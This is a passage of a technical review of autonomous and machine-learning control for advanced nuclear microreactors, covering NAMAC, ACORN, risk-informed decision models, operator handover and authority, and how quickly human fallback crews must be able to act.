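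The three worst cases are sudden failures, when an operator would most need good advice. NAMAC's checker is meant to respond by ordering a shutdown. In the demonstration, however, the first check came at 100 seconds, which would be late for a pump that stops in 10 seconds. The plant would still need a separate protection system that acts sooner.

In the tests, Lin and colleagues also told NAMAC how far the failing pump's torque would fall and when, although it was supposed to work out those values for itself, as it would have to in a real accident. They tested only one kind of accident, a loss of flow from one pump. They also used the same simulation program for training and testing, so any mistake in its physics would affect both the forecasts and the results used to judge them.

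### When the diagnosis is wrong

NAMAC's diagnosis twin infers fuel temperature from sodium temperatures at three places, so small errors in those readings can cause larger errors in the estimate. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding random noise of 0.1%, or less than one degree, to one temperature at a time. Noise in the temperature of the sodium leaving the core raised the chosen network's typical fuel-temperature error on its training cases from about 1.4 degrees to about 14 (mean squared errors of 1.9 and 193).

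A simpler network handled noise on the outlet sensor much better but did worse with noise on the other two sensors. Lin and colleagues chose the more complex network because it was more accurate for pump failures of unfamiliar size. In separate case studies they cite, a four-input version tolerated chosen amounts of drift and noise. The outlet-sensor results still suggest that "robust to noise" is too broad a description, because the same network can tolerate errors in one sensor and greatly amplify them in another.

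The discrepancy checker might not catch a bad diagnosis. Its 10% threshold, which the researchers chose only for demonstration, allows a fuel-temperature error of about 61 degrees at the normal temperature of 606 °C. That is about three-quarters of the 79-degree margin between the normal temperature and the 685 °C limit.

The checker may miss drift in the sodium sensors. It compares the forecast fuel temperature with a later estimate from the diagnosis twin, and both depend on those sensors. If the sensors have drifted, both temperatures may be wrong by a similar amount and still match. The checker can more easily catch a sensor error that appears suddenly between the forecast and the check.

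*Development of A Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System for Advanced Reactors* (Lin, 2022) reports error rates for safety decisions on NAMAC's training simulations. Tested alone, the prognosis twin had a 0.8% rate of predicting that an unsafe outcome would be safe. When the test also included errors from the earlier stages, that rate fell to 0.2%, but the false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 1.7%. Because the errors of separate parts do not simply add up, testing each part alone would misstate the error rates of the whole system.

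Those rates apply only to familiar conditions. Lin also compared cases in which the test accidents lay outside the range used for training. The test error was 0.08 when the plant states still resembled some in the training data, and 43.03 when they did not. The training error was 0.01 in both cases, so a developer looking only at training results would have had no warning.

### Scoring trust in the twins

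NAMAC's developers later added a way to detect unfamiliar conditions. *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2024) describes a data coverage assessment, which estimates how uncertain a neural network is because of gaps in its training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system labels the current state "uncovered". During a discrepancy check, an uncovered state leads to a shutdown, even if the forecast and the measurements appear to agree.

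If NAMAC encounters a state that its current diagnosis twin does not cover while making a recommendation, it searches a library for another twin. Wang and colleagues assume that the library always contains a suitable one. That is reasonable for testing the rest of the method, but it excludes accidents for which nobody has trained a twin.

They also combine different kinds of evidence into an overall degree of belief that NAMAC gives correct recommendations. They calculate one figure for the system as developed and another for the system in operation. For the first, they rated the evidence on each point as high, medium or low and converted the ratings to 100%, 70% and 20%. Averaging the ratings in each group gives these scores:

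| What must be adequate | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | 45% |
| Training of the twins | 30% | 85% |
| Testing of the twins | 20% | 20% |
| Requirements for the twins | 10% | 100%, by assumption |

The weighted average for the twins is 57.5%. The published figure for the whole system is 70% because Wang and colleagues also assume that the system's structure is fully adequate. They chose the weights and conversions using their own judgement. The low ratings are probably more useful than the total because they show specific gaps, such as the lack of validation for predicted peak fuel temperature.

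For a system in operation, every condition has to hold, so the method multiplies the confidence in each one:

0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 ≈ 0.79

The two values of 0.9 reflect limited confidence in the checker's limits for power and fuel temperature. The values near 1 for the twins come mostly from tests of the coverage assessment. The first 1 represents complete confidence in power measurements from working sensors. Wang and colleagues regard the result of 79% as a lower bound on confidence, given their assumptions. It does not mean that 21% of recommendations would be wrong.

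One of those assumptions, made by Wang and colleagues, is that failed sensors would be detected reliably, although NAMAC has no method for detecting them. If there were instead a 5% chance of an undetected fault that made the advice wrong, the score would fall from 79% to about 75%. We can therefore infer little from the score about how NAMAC would perform with a power sensor that reads 4% low.

### ACORN and the failed heat pipe

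Idaho's Autonomous Control for Reactor Technologies (ACORN) adapts its plant model when conditions change. It uses model predictive control, with a model fitted to simulation data. Lin, Oncken and Agarwal, in *Anticipatory Control for Microreactor*, write the controller's task in this form:

minimise Σ l(xₖ, uₖ), subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

Here xₖ is the plant's state at step k, uₖ is the control action, l is the penalty for missing the target and f is the fitted model. The controller must also keep temperatures and actions within set limits. If f is wrong, the controller may choose an action that stays within the limits in its forecast but breaks them in the plant.

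Researchers tried three kinds of fitted model on a simulated test unit that has 37 heat pipes in a steel block and uses electric heater rods instead of nuclear fuel. Neural networks followed sharp changes in the target temperature better than a simpler set of fitted equations did, but their predictions fluctuated more.

The main fault test concerns the failure of one heat pipe. ACORN compares measured and predicted temperatures:

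discrepancy = |T_measured − T_predicted| / T_measured

If the discrepancy is large enough and matches a known pattern of failure, ACORN replaces its normal plant model with one trained in advance for that failure. In the simulation, the researchers compared this adaptive controller with one that kept using the normal model. After switching models, the adaptive controller accurately predicted the damaged unit's behavior and followed the target power. It changed its commands in time to avoid a predicted breach of a temperature limit, and kept the final temperatures within their limits.

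The failure type was therefore known beforehand, so ACORN had to recognise the failure but not learn how a damaged unit behaves. In its flow diagram, ACORN appears to keep using the normal model when a failure pattern is unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues left cases where several heat pipes fail, as in the drum example, to future work.

Oncken, Lin and Agarwal (2024) argue in *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Heat Pipe–Cooled Microreactors* that a controller should be able either to run a damaged reactor or to shut it down safely, because repairs at a remote site are difficult and customers need continuous power. As with NAMAC, the same simulation supplied the training data and served as the test plant.

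Idaho National Laboratory's *ACORN* page describes the system as reliable for this virtual reactor "during normal and abnormal conditions". Oncken, Lin and Agarwal simulated one abnormal condition, the failure of a single heat pipe. The severity of a second failure would depend mainly on the reactor's physical margins. The Los Alamos National Laboratory report *Effects of Heat Pipe Failures in Microreactors* calculates that one failed pipe raises the temperature of the surrounding pipes by 15 °C and two raise it by 50 °C. It concludes that designers could easily leave enough margin to prevent the failures from spreading. A controller that misses the second failure and raises the power would use up some of that margin.

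### Learning from new measurements

Idaho has also developed a controller that can adapt to a failure without a ready-made model of it. *Adaptive Data-Driven Model Predictive Control for Heat Pipe Microreactors* (Lin, Zastrow and colleagues, 2023) describes how the controller compares predicted power with measured power at every step. If the difference exceeds a limit, the controller retrains selected layers of the network on recent measurements and leaves the rest unchanged, so that the network keeps most of what it has already learned.

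The slides by Lin, Oncken and Agarwal include a test of this approach. They gave the controller a network trained on one reactor model and had it control another. The table shows the typical errors in watts:

| Plant model | Error in predicted power | Error in following the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 510 | 650 |
| Network with updates | 224 | 215 |
| Network with optimised updates | 131 | 179 |
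| Perfect model | 0 | 168 |

Even a perfect model left a tracking error of 168 watts, so the optimised updates removed about 98% of the error that came from using the wrong model. This is the best evidence in these studies that a controller can adapt to behaviour it has not learned, although the mismatch was between two simulated reactors.

The same method could make a sensor fault worse. Suppose the power sensor starts reading 4% low while the plant stays the same. The network predicts 100% and the sensor shows 96%. The published update rule treats the measurement as correct and retrains the network to predict 96%. That removes the discrepancy, which was the evidence that something was wrong, and the controller raises the true power to about 104%. To prevent this, the controller would need an independent measurement to determine, before retraining, whether the plant or the sensor had changed.

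Learned models can also perform erratically without any fault. In *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, Agarwal (2025) compared controllers on a point-kinetics model of Purdue University's research reactor. The neural-network controller had a mean squared error of 0.0006 when the action interval was 1 second, 2.09 at 5 seconds and 0.0013 at 10 seconds. The slides don't explain the jump at 5 seconds, which did not occur with PID or with a predictive controller that used simpler fitted equations.

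AI is an optional module in ACORN, so developers can choose a simpler model. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a survey in which only 21% of respondents regarded AI as necessary for autonomy. The survey had 47 responses, including 17 from advanced reactor developers.

### Running on with worn parts

Even an accurate controller has to determine when to stop relying on worn equipment. A project by MIT, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Oak Ridge National Laboratory treats this as a trade-off between continued output and the cost of failure. Golay, Kang and colleagues, in *Design of Risk-Informed Autonomous Operation for Advanced Reactors*, use a Markov decision process, which finds the action with the best expected long-term result:

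V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, R is the immediate reward for action a, and P is the probability that the action leads to state s′. A state might be "pump motor worn, steam generator healthy". The method works backwards from the end of the period, so it can select an action with a smaller immediate reward to avoid a likely loss later.

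The researchers first tried this on a simulated water-heating system with a broken pipe. The controller had to balance continued operation against the risk of crossing a trip limit. The scoring deducted 0.1 points for releasing water from a backup tank and 1 point for starting an emergency pump, so it favored the tank when the tank was enough.

A second case used a simulated sodium-cooled reactor producing 300 megawatts of heat. The penalty was 15 points for a failed steam generator and 5 for a failed pump motor. The best plan for four successive periods was to run at 100%, 100%, 90% and 90% of full power. It reduced power in the last two periods because limiting wear on the parts was by then worth more than the extra electricity.

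As a hypothetical example, suppose that running at 100% power instead of 90% adds 0.3 points to the controller's score, and a steam generator failure subtracts 15. If full power raises the chance of failure by 1 percentage point, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 15 = 0.15, so full power is better. If it raises the chance by 3 percentage points, the expected penalty is 0.45, and the controller should reduce power. The choice depends on the size of the penalties, so whoever sets them also decides how much risk the plant takes.

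In a third case, the reactor could use its steam to generate electricity or make hydrogen. The best plan switched from an 85/15 split to electricity alone at 15:00, when electricity became more valuable. A controller that followed only prices would have switched back when the price fell that evening, but the plan did not, because each movement of the valve carried a risk of failure.

These decisions depend on accurate estimates of wear. For the steam generator, the researchers modelled creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under stress:

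t_f = 10^(L/T − C)

Here t_f is the time to failure, T is the temperature in kelvin, L depends on the stress and C is a constant. With illustrative values of L = 20,000 and C = 20, a tube lasts 100,000 hours at 800 K but only about 57,000 hours at 808 K. A temperature sensor that reads 1% low could lead the controller to overestimate the tube's life by more than three-quarters and keep the reactor at full power for too long.

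The project's method for diagnosing a fan motor has a related weakness because it leaves out sensor failures. It calculates the probability of each of eight motor faults from four symptoms, such as noise and an overheating bearing. In one example, it gives a 99.33% probability that the bearing is seriously short of grease. A falsely high bearing temperature would raise the estimated probability of a motor fault, because the model includes no other cause for the reading.

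### Rare states and unforeseen states

A controller can learn to handle states that rarely occur in operation if they can be simulated. NAMAC's developers, for example, can simulate the loss of a pump thousands of times so that a controller learns a good response. But more training on the same simulator does not help with an unforeseen state, which is one that nobody put in the simulator, the fault list or the library of models.

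The tests mostly address rare states, or new versions of states that the developers already knew about:

| Test | What was new | What the developers already knew or supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Tunkle and colleagues' networks | Patterns of demand, noise and a disabled drum | The reactor equations |
| NAMAC's 46 pump failures | The speed and size of the failure | The type, timing and size of the failure, and the simulator |
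| ACORN with a failed heat pipe | The change from a healthy unit to a damaged one | A trained model of the damaged unit |
| ACORN with online updates | A reactor that behaved differently from the training model | Reliable measurements |
| Golay and colleagues' decisions | The sequence in which parts wore out | Every possible state and its cost |

Developers cannot deliberately test a state that nobody has thought of, but they could approximate one by having a separate team choose the faults without telling the team that builds the controller, ideally using a different simulator. In the NRC's STPA workshops, known flaws were similarly hidden from the participants. None of the controller tests in the table used a separate team in this way.

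Agarwal's 2026 plan for testing ACORN at Purdue partly addresses this question. It proposes scenarios with sensor drift, heavy noise, false data and an "unanticipated transient", in which reactivity changes gradually or suddenly. The team would know of the change in advance, but the controller might not. According to NucNet, an Idaho team has since made live autonomous adjustments to the Purdue reactor's power.

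General safeguards can help because they work without identifying the cause of a problem. A discrepancy checker can call for a shutdown when the plant stops matching its forecast, and a protection system can trip on high temperature alone. Both work only if the problem appears in their measurements. The double heat-pipe failure in the drum example might not appear there unless the reactor had the extra temperature sensors proposed earlier.

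## Can operators lose authority, and can control be handed back safely?

If neither the controller nor the protection system notices a problem, the remaining safeguard is a person who takes over. Suppose that, in the drum example, a technician visiting the site suspects that two neighbouring heat pipes have failed and wants to stop the controller from raising the power. Three things could prevent this:

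- The design gives the technician no way to overrule the controller.
- The design includes an override, but the fuel overheats before the technician can use it.
- The technician has an override and enough time, but sees a comfortable margin on the screen and concludes that the controller is probably right.

Adding a manual switch helps only operators who have no way to take control. Operators who react too late need an earlier warning or a plant that changes state more slowly, and those who defer to the machine need a good reason to doubt it.

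### Where authority moves

NRC staff have proposed a framework that shows which parts of a decision a machine has taken over. In *Cybersecurity Considerations of Autonomy in Nuclear Facilities (Cybersecurity Licensing Activities)*, Kim, Lawson-Jenkins and colleagues combine five automation levels from existing NRC guidance with the military strategist John Boyd's four decision tasks: observe (gather data), orient (work out what the data mean), decide and act. A system can be at a different level for each task, so a developer would describe it by filling in a grid. Kim and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such a grid to question developers, but they describe it as an illustration that needs more research.

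Their worked example is a security patrol, not reactor control. A robot finds an unlocked cabinet, and someone has to determine whether it holds critical digital equipment. The table shows the "orient" task at each level:

| Level | Operators' general role | Who determines what is in the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Do everything | A guard, with no robot |
| Shared operation | Do some tasks by hand | The robot collects information and staff interpret it |
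| Operation by consent | Approve actions and supervise closely | Staff watch live images and tell the robot what else to record |
| Operation by exception | Approve critical decisions | The robot identifies the equipment and may call in staff if it is critical |
| Autonomous operation | Monitor, and act as backup | The robot, which may send its findings to staff |

At every level, the robot is allowed to lock the cabinet but not to touch the critical equipment inside, so people keep authority over the most sensitive actions. At the upper levels, however, they lose control over the information. Under operation by exception, staff may learn of a problem only if the robot classifies it as one.

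The same thing could happen at a reactor. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve any increase in power after a heat pipe fails. In the drum example, the neural network does not detect the double failure, so the controller does not prompt the operator for approval. The operator still has formal authority but does not know there is a decision to make. Giving operators direct readings from the extra temperature sensors proposed earlier would help, because those readings do not pass through the network.

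The clearest loss of authority is at the top level of the NRC scale, where operators cannot normally disable the system and act as backup only "if necessary, feasible, and permitted". That would be hard to reconcile with Oak Ridge's rule that the autonomous system must never override an operator's command. Kim and colleagues say that developers must define how people and the machine share each task, when an operator must consent, and when a person must intervene.

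There is a case for giving operators fewer controls. Morrow and Hughes Green note that designs that rely on people to intervene in unanticipated conditions raise very different problems from designs that leave them only a basic manual shutdown. Operators who can only shut the reactor down have to know when to do it, but they don't have to stay in practice at turning control drums. But they also can't choose a milder action, such as holding the reactor at 60% power so that the town keeps its heating.

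### The Arkansas incident

*Operator Performance Issues Involving Reactivity Management at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a draft of a notice that the NRC issued the following year, describes an incident at a large conventional plant in which operators had an override within reach but did not use it.

On 25 April 2010, Unit 1 of Arkansas Nuclear One was returning to service after refuelling. A heat balance put its power at about 20%, but the nuclear instruments read about 30%, so technicians were going to adjust the instruments to match. Because the automatic control system used the same instruments to position the control rods, the procedure required an operator to switch rod control to manual first.

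A technician told the operator, "We are ready to place ICS to manual", meaning the integrated control system. The operator replied, "ICS is in manual", but rod control was still in automatic. When the technicians adjusted the instruments, the control system withdrew the rods for about 38 seconds. It presumably treated a fall in the power reading as a fall in power, like the controller whose power sensor drifts low.

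The protection system tripped the reactor on high power (an indicated 49.55%) and high coolant pressure. The operators did not have time to work out why the rods were moving and stop them.

The NRC attributes the incident to a failure to follow the procedure, miscommunication, the lack of a pre-job briefing and poor supervision. These are mostly human and organisational failures, but a design change could also have helped. For example, an interlock could block rod withdrawal during calibration unless rod control is in manual. A display beside the technicians could show the actual mode, so they would not have to rely on a spoken answer. This would matter even more at a remotely operated site, where the technician might be at the reactor and the operator hundreds of miles away.

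The control system at Arkansas was conventional automation with no learned component, so the incident is evidence about handover rather than AI. It also supports keeping the protection system independent, because that system ended the event when the operators could not.

Manual control also carries a risk of error. The same draft describes a March 2008 event at River Bend Station in Louisiana, where an operator withdrawing control rods one at a time read out the wrong target and moved six rods to position 24 instead of position 20. A second operator was there to check each step but could not easily see the plan, which was on the first operator's lap. The second operator noticed the mistake during the seventh withdrawal.

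### A European STPA of handover

*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025), a European study by engineers at the consultancy Mott MacDonald, applies STPA to handover. It does not analyse a US design. It defines the hazard as an inadequate transfer of responsibilities, in either direction, that leads to a temporary or permanent loss of control over radiological hazards, and cites Arkansas as an example of a transfer that nobody completed.

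Their scale has five levels. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 2 the machine supports the person with alarms, displays and trend analysis. At level 3 the person and the machine share control. At level 4 the machine controls the process while a person constantly supervises it, on site or remotely. At level 5 the machine makes all decisions except strategic ones, such as maintenance decisions.

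Mascherona and colleagues exclude level 5 because they assume that every practical nuclear system will keep a person sharing control or supervising. They analyse levels 3 and 4, where control can pass back and forth. The study is relevant to a microreactor with a remote supervisor, but it does not address whether a reactor could run safely without one.

They list seven generic control actions:

1. The person watches for "fallback triggers", which are signs that a person should intervene, such as a breached safety margin, an automation fault or a plant state outside the design limits.
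2. The machine watches for the same triggers and checks itself for faults.
3. The machine asks the person to take over.
4. The person asks the machine to give back control.
5. The person takes control, overriding the machine.
6. The person passes control to the machine.
7. The machine takes control, overriding the person.

Each can be unsafe in several ways. The main ones, in shortened form, are:

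| Direction of transfer | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|
| Machine to person | The machine misses a trigger, or asks for help only after a critical phase has begun |
| Machine to person | The machine stops watching for triggers before the person has finished taking over |
| Machine to person | The person keeps watching a trigger that has already appeared instead of taking over |
| Machine to person | The person takes over without understanding the plant's state, or does not complete the takeover |
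| Person to machine | The person passes control to the machine while a trigger is showing |
| Person to machine | The person keeps control during a phase that only the machine can handle safely |
| Person to machine | The machine fails to take over from an inactive or incapacitated person, or does so too late |

The published list, which Mascherona and colleagues describe as a fragment of their results, omits an important case in which the controller takes over from a person who is acting correctly. For example, a technician might turn the drums to lower the power and then wait for the core to cool. If the controller treats this wait as inactivity, it could take over and raise the power again. The seventh control action makes this possible, so a full analysis of a particular reactor would have to include this case.

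The identified causes fall into three groups. The machine may receive wrong or missing feedback, have a hardware fault, or run software with wrong requirements or gaps in its training data. It may also mistake noise for a real signal or prioritize a less important task. The person may trust the automation too much or too little, lack training, or be tired or distracted. The display may present a trigger badly.

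Gaps in the training data are especially problematic because they can both cause a wrong control action and prevent a handover to the operator. In the drum example, the network estimates a comfortable margin, so the controller raises the power and nothing triggers a handover. A self-check that uses the same estimate would miss the error, so at least some triggers need to come from separate instruments.

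Mascherona and colleagues do not conclude that handover is safe or unsafe in general. They use the UK standard that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. For a particular plant, the developer would have to:

- identify and address the causes of a bad handover;
- apply established good practice;
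- add safety margins and other defences against causes that nobody has identified;
- estimate the probability of failure, if the regulator requires it.

The study does a generic version of the first task. It does not estimate how often handovers fail or test one with operators.

### Gaps in the US guidance

US regulators also lack sufficient guidance on automation that changes the operator's role during operation. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review by NRC staff, discusses "adaptive automation", which takes on more or less work as conditions change, such as when an operator is overloaded. The review describes an earlier study by Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, which found the NRC's guidance sufficient for some aspects of these systems, such as monitoring and failure detection, but insufficient for the conditions that trigger a change and for operators' shifting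 roles, which are central to handover.

The NRC's main technical basis for reviewing how designers divide work between people and machines dates from 1983. The 2025 review found that many of the methods published since then are qualitative and descriptive. In late August 2026, the NRC's online list of technical reports, *Research Information Letters* (2026), still gave no publication date for a planned report on the subject.

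Idaho National Laboratory's 2025 report, *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, uses public information to survey how developers might monitor and control reactors, from highly automated to fully autonomous operation. It aims to begin identifying the human-factors issues for which the NRC may need new or updated guidance. Later reports may examine whether the existing guidance is adequate. The report does not analyze hazards or test operators. The NRC followed it in May 2026 with an assessment of what further technical work it needs on autonomous operation.

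### Can people who only supervise still take over?

Many people in the field expect operators to do little until something goes wrong. Agarwal presented early results in September 2025 from a survey about how much human action advanced reactors would need:

| Phase of operation | Extensive | Moderate | Limited or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Dynamic phase | 5% | 46% | 49% |
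| Startup and shutdown | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Abnormal conditions | 34% | 37% | 29% |

In the survey, 71% of respondents expected at least moderate human action in abnormal conditions, while 79% expected little or none in steady operation. If reactors ran this way, operators would have the most to do in abnormal conditions, after little practice in steady operation. The percentages imply only about 38 answers for each phase, and the survey was still open. Respondents ranked human factors only fourth among six challenges, behind the regulatory path, cybersecurity and cost.

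Morrow and Hughes Green say that long quiet periods can lower operators' engagement, and that an abnormal event then suddenly demands a great deal of thought. They say this pattern already occurs in current plants and expect it to be stronger in advanced reactors. Operators who rarely perform a critical action by hand may also lose the skill, so they need regular practice in realistic simulations. Too much trust in the automation can leave an error uncorrected, and too little can lead to unnecessary intervention.

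Bye (2026) raises similar concerns in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a discussion paper from the Halden project in Norway. The paper questions whether safety analysts can still assume that people will be able to intervene after a long period of only monitoring. Bye is also concerned about future operators who have only ever monitored. Occasional refresher training would not be enough for them because they would never have developed the skills needed to intervene.

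Bye nevertheless thinks people will always have a role in safety, because some design assumptions will turn out to be wrong. This strengthens the case for keeping a human fallback, but it also means the fallback has to work in situations nobody could write a procedure for.

These concerns are plausible, but the evidence here is mostly expert judgement. Bye reports no experiment, and Morrow and Hughes Green give no measurements of how operators perform after long periods of supervision. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which people's awareness of the situation tended to fall as automation increased, but they did not test reactor operators. In a direct test, licensed operators would supervise a simulated reactor for several hours before the automation failed. Researchers could then measure how long operators took to notice the failure, whether they identified its cause, and how many takeovers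 they completed correctly. A comparison group that had been operating the reactor by hand would show how much of the difficulty came from supervision.

The NRC and Idaho identified this problem more than a decade ago. The NRC's *Human-Performance Issues Related to the Design and Operation of Small Modular Reactors* (2012) listed high levels of automation as a potential issue. Its researchers had little detailed information about how small reactors would operate, so they also studied drone operations, oil refineries and remote intensive-care units.

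In *Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, Oxstrand, Joe and colleagues (2013) asked how designers could preserve operators' awareness and ability to regain manual control under near-autonomous operation. Their report presents a model and research plans, including experiments comparing levels of automation, but no results.

Kim and colleagues use the term "automation conundrum" for the possibility that better automation makes a system more reliable but makes people less able to take over. The plant can still become safer overall. Suppose the automation fails once in 100 demands and operators recover from 90% of those failures, so that one demand in 1,000 ends in an uncorrected failure. If better automation fails only once in 1,000 demands, and less practised operators recover from half of those failures, the rate falls to one in 2,000.

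That argument requires a realistic failure rate for the automation. Simulation tests cannot provide one for unforeseen states, where human judgement might be most valuable.

### Systems that only give advice

One way to keep people in charge is to let the machine recommend actions but not carry them out. NAMAC works this way. With this design, bad advice has no effect on the plant if the operator does nothing.

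However, the operator may have little independent basis for rejecting the advice. In the pump-failure demonstration, NAMAC did most of what the NRC framework calls the "orient" task and much of the "decide" task, leaving a person to approve the result. The recommended action was due 48 seconds after the plant data it was based on were collected, so an operator would have had at most 48 seconds to check it.

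Deference is hard to prevent because accepting the advice would usually be reasonable if the system had a good record. Suppose an operator receives one recommendation a week and one in 500 is wrong. The operator would see a wrong recommendation about once every ten years and would get almost no practice at recognising one. Bye points out that people can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right, so good performance does not ensure that people trust a system when they should.

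Better explanations may help. Bye doubts that anyone can fully explain an AI system's inner workings to an operator, but thinks a system might be able to give the reasons for its conclusions. NAMAC, for example, could show which sodium temperatures its fuel estimate depends on and whether the current state resembles its training data. An operator who knew that a sensor measuring one of those temperatures had been unreliable would then have a specific reason to reject NAMAC's advice.

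Advice-only operation also removes much of the saving that motivates autonomous microreactors, because someone has to be available to accept the advice. One remote operator could do this for several reactors, but would then have less time to check each recommendation.

Bye suggests giving operators a random mixture of good and bad advice so that they have to stay active, but says this may be a "too wild idea". On a running reactor, it would create a new hazard, since an operator might follow the bad advice. In a training simulator it would be safe, and the share of bad recommendations that operators accepted would directly measure how much they defer to the machine.

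## What are people expected to do when the automation fails, and how soon?

An operator who rightly distrusts the automation must still act before the reactor becomes unsafe. This may take seconds in a conventional control room, but staff may have to fly to an unstaffed site. A human fallback therefore works only if the reactor can stay safe without intervention for longer than people need to arrive and complete the necessary actions.

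The US has two main approaches to judging what people must do when the automation fails. Sandia's 2020 report for the NRC sorts reactors by how soon someone has to act, and accepts an unstaffed site if help can arrive in time. The NRC's 2026 licensing rule sets a stricter test for the plants it regulates most lightly, which must reach a safe end state without relying on anyone to act. The rule still requires a licensed operator to monitor the reactor, though not necessarily on site.

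### Sandia's four classes of human action

For the Sandia report, Fleming and colleagues reviewed the literature and held three interviews with five experts in November 2019. Three worked at the NRC, one at the Electric Power Research Institute and one at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The group was small and included no reactor vendor, and most of the designs they discussed were far from finished.

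All five experts expected microreactors to become more autonomous, with operators mainly monitoring. They disagreed about whether an emergency would need an immediate human response, perhaps partly because they had different reactors in mind. The Los Alamos expert had worked on small reactors for military bases and spacecraft, and pictured a person who starts the reactor, stops it and perhaps turns a dial to adjust its output. If a military reactor broke, its owner would shut it down and ship it back. The Electric Power Research Institute expert thought human monitoring of an autonomous reactor would be redundant.

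The NRC experts were fairly relaxed about a reactor whose physics would shut it down, but less confident in moving parts that depend on complex control logic "without human backstop".

Fleming and colleagues then sorted human actions into four classes, according to how quickly a passive safety system would stop working without help:

| Class | What happens to the passive system | Who has to act | Rough time |
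|---|---|---|---|
| Generally none needed | Its surroundings hardly change, for example because heat escapes to the open air | Nobody, on site or on standby | None |
| Long term | It degrades very slowly | A crew that brings equipment from elsewhere | About 24 hours |
| Medium term | It degrades too fast for outside help | Operators on site, with equipment stored there | A few hours after extra staff can arrive |
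| Short term | It degrades too fast for anyone to bring in a replacement | Trained operators already at the right place | Soon after the event |

The times come from FLEX, guidance the US nuclear industry wrote after the 2011 Fukushima accident on keeping fuel cool with portable equipment. FLEX assumes extra staff start to arrive within 6 hours, equipment stored on site takes over by about 8 hours, and off-site equipment takes at least 24 hours to arrive.

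The time available also limits what people can do. Short-term actions have to be simple, such as pressing a button or opening a valve, while long-term ones can involve moving heavy equipment across a region. Fleming and colleagues add that in an emergency the crew may face a situation their procedures do not cover. They then have to work out what is happening before they can act, which takes longer. Estimates of repair time are therefore least reliable for unforeseen plant states, where the automation is most likely to need help.

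An unstaffed site has no one present to act in either of the last two classes. A remote operator could perform a simple short-term action if the link worked, but automatic equipment would be safer. In the early MIT design, for example, a shutdown delay of tens of seconds seemed likely to matter.

The classes also don't cover a controller that raises the power at the wrong moment. They describe how long a passive safety system lasts, so they fit a blocked heat path or a damaged heat exchanger. The deadline for a controller error depends instead on how fast the drums can turn and how much margin the fuel has, and someone would have to calculate it separately.

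### A crew 36 hours away

Twenty-four hours is a planning figure for large plants with good roads. Fleming and colleagues warn that outside help could take considerably longer to reach microreactors at remote sites, where many developers hope to sell them.

A simple condition tests whether a travelling crew can serve as the fallback:

T_safe > T_notice + T_travel + T_work

T_safe is how long the reactor stays safe without help. The other terms are the time to notice the problem and send a crew, the time to reach the site, and the time to do the work.

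Suppose the heat-pipe reactor in the drum example stops producing power after a fault, and its passive cooling lasts 24 hours before someone has to clear a blocked air duct. The remote monitor needs 2 hours to recognise the problem and assemble a crew, the nearest crew is 36 hours away, and the repair takes 4 hours. The crew would finish after 2 + 36 + 4 = 42 hours, which is 18 hours too late. Assuming instead that help comes in about a day, as in the FLEX figure, would make the reactor look safe to leave unstaffed.

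The owner could base a crew within 18 hours of the site (24 − 2 − 4), or buy a reactor whose cooling lasts longer than 42 hours. Longer periods are plausible, at least for somewhat bigger plants, such as two of the small modular reactors that Fleming and colleagues reviewed. The designers of mPower claimed it could go at least 72 hours without operator action after a design-basis accident, meaning one the plant must be designed to withstand. Westinghouse claimed its reactor could go seven days before needing more water.

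Even 72 hours may be too short in bad weather. A two-day storm that grounded the crew's aircraft would raise the total to 90 hours. The same storm could cut the data link, so the monitor might not learn that the duct was blocked. The owner would need a rule to send a crew whenever contact is lost, even without evidence of a fault.

The example also shows that a reactor's class depends partly on its site. This reactor needs only long-term action if a crew is two hours away. If the crew is 36 hours away, the reactor's cooling degrades too fast for help to arrive in time, so it falls into the medium-term class, which calls for operators on site. A developer therefore cannot certify a design as "safe to leave unstaffed" without also stating the longest acceptable travel time.

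### The STPA that Sandia proposed

To apply the condition above, a developer needs a list of the situations in which people have to act. Fleming and colleagues proposed using STPA to produce one. They recommend that a designer first describe how people will run the plant and what functions it has to perform, then use STPA to find where a person might need to intervene. Only then does the designer choose the level of automation and design the displays. The designer can go back and forth between the hazard analysis and the choice of automation until the two are consistent.

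It makes sense to analyze the hazards before deciding whether to remove the operators, because removing them creates new hazards. If the analysis starts after that decision, the analyst can only look for ways to reduce those hazards.

Fleming and colleagues at Sandia left an STPA of microreactor automation as future work. They said it should cover a person supervising reactors through a remote monitoring and control system like those used for wind farms and power grids. Eggers and colleagues later analyzed one MARVEL command, which covers a small part of this, for a reactor with operators in a nearby control room. Sandia therefore offered a good method for filling in its classes but did not produce the resulting list of actions and deadlines.

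### The local crew in the NRC's ground rules

*Ground Rules for Regulatory Feasibility of Remote Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*, NRC document ML21291A024, is less optimistic about unstaffed sites. One of its eleven key findings, as listed in slides by Culler and colleagues, is that developers must identify "minimal risk conditions", which are safe states for the plant to reach after a credible fault or accident. In most cases the expected state is a safe and stable shutdown.

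Another finding is that the remote operator's duties depend on these conditions, on the level of automation, and on how soon a person has to intervene. As in the Sandia approach, the time available determines the operator's job. According to the findings, operators of highly automated, inherently safe plants are also expected to have less training and lighter licensing oversight.

The ninth finding is that a local crew for quick emergency response, based on site or nearby, is "unavoidable". Of all the findings, this is the most awkward for the economics of microreactors. The cheapest arrangement that Naranjo de Candido and colleagues priced has 0.10 employees per reactor, while staffing one local post around the clock takes five employees, fifty times as many.

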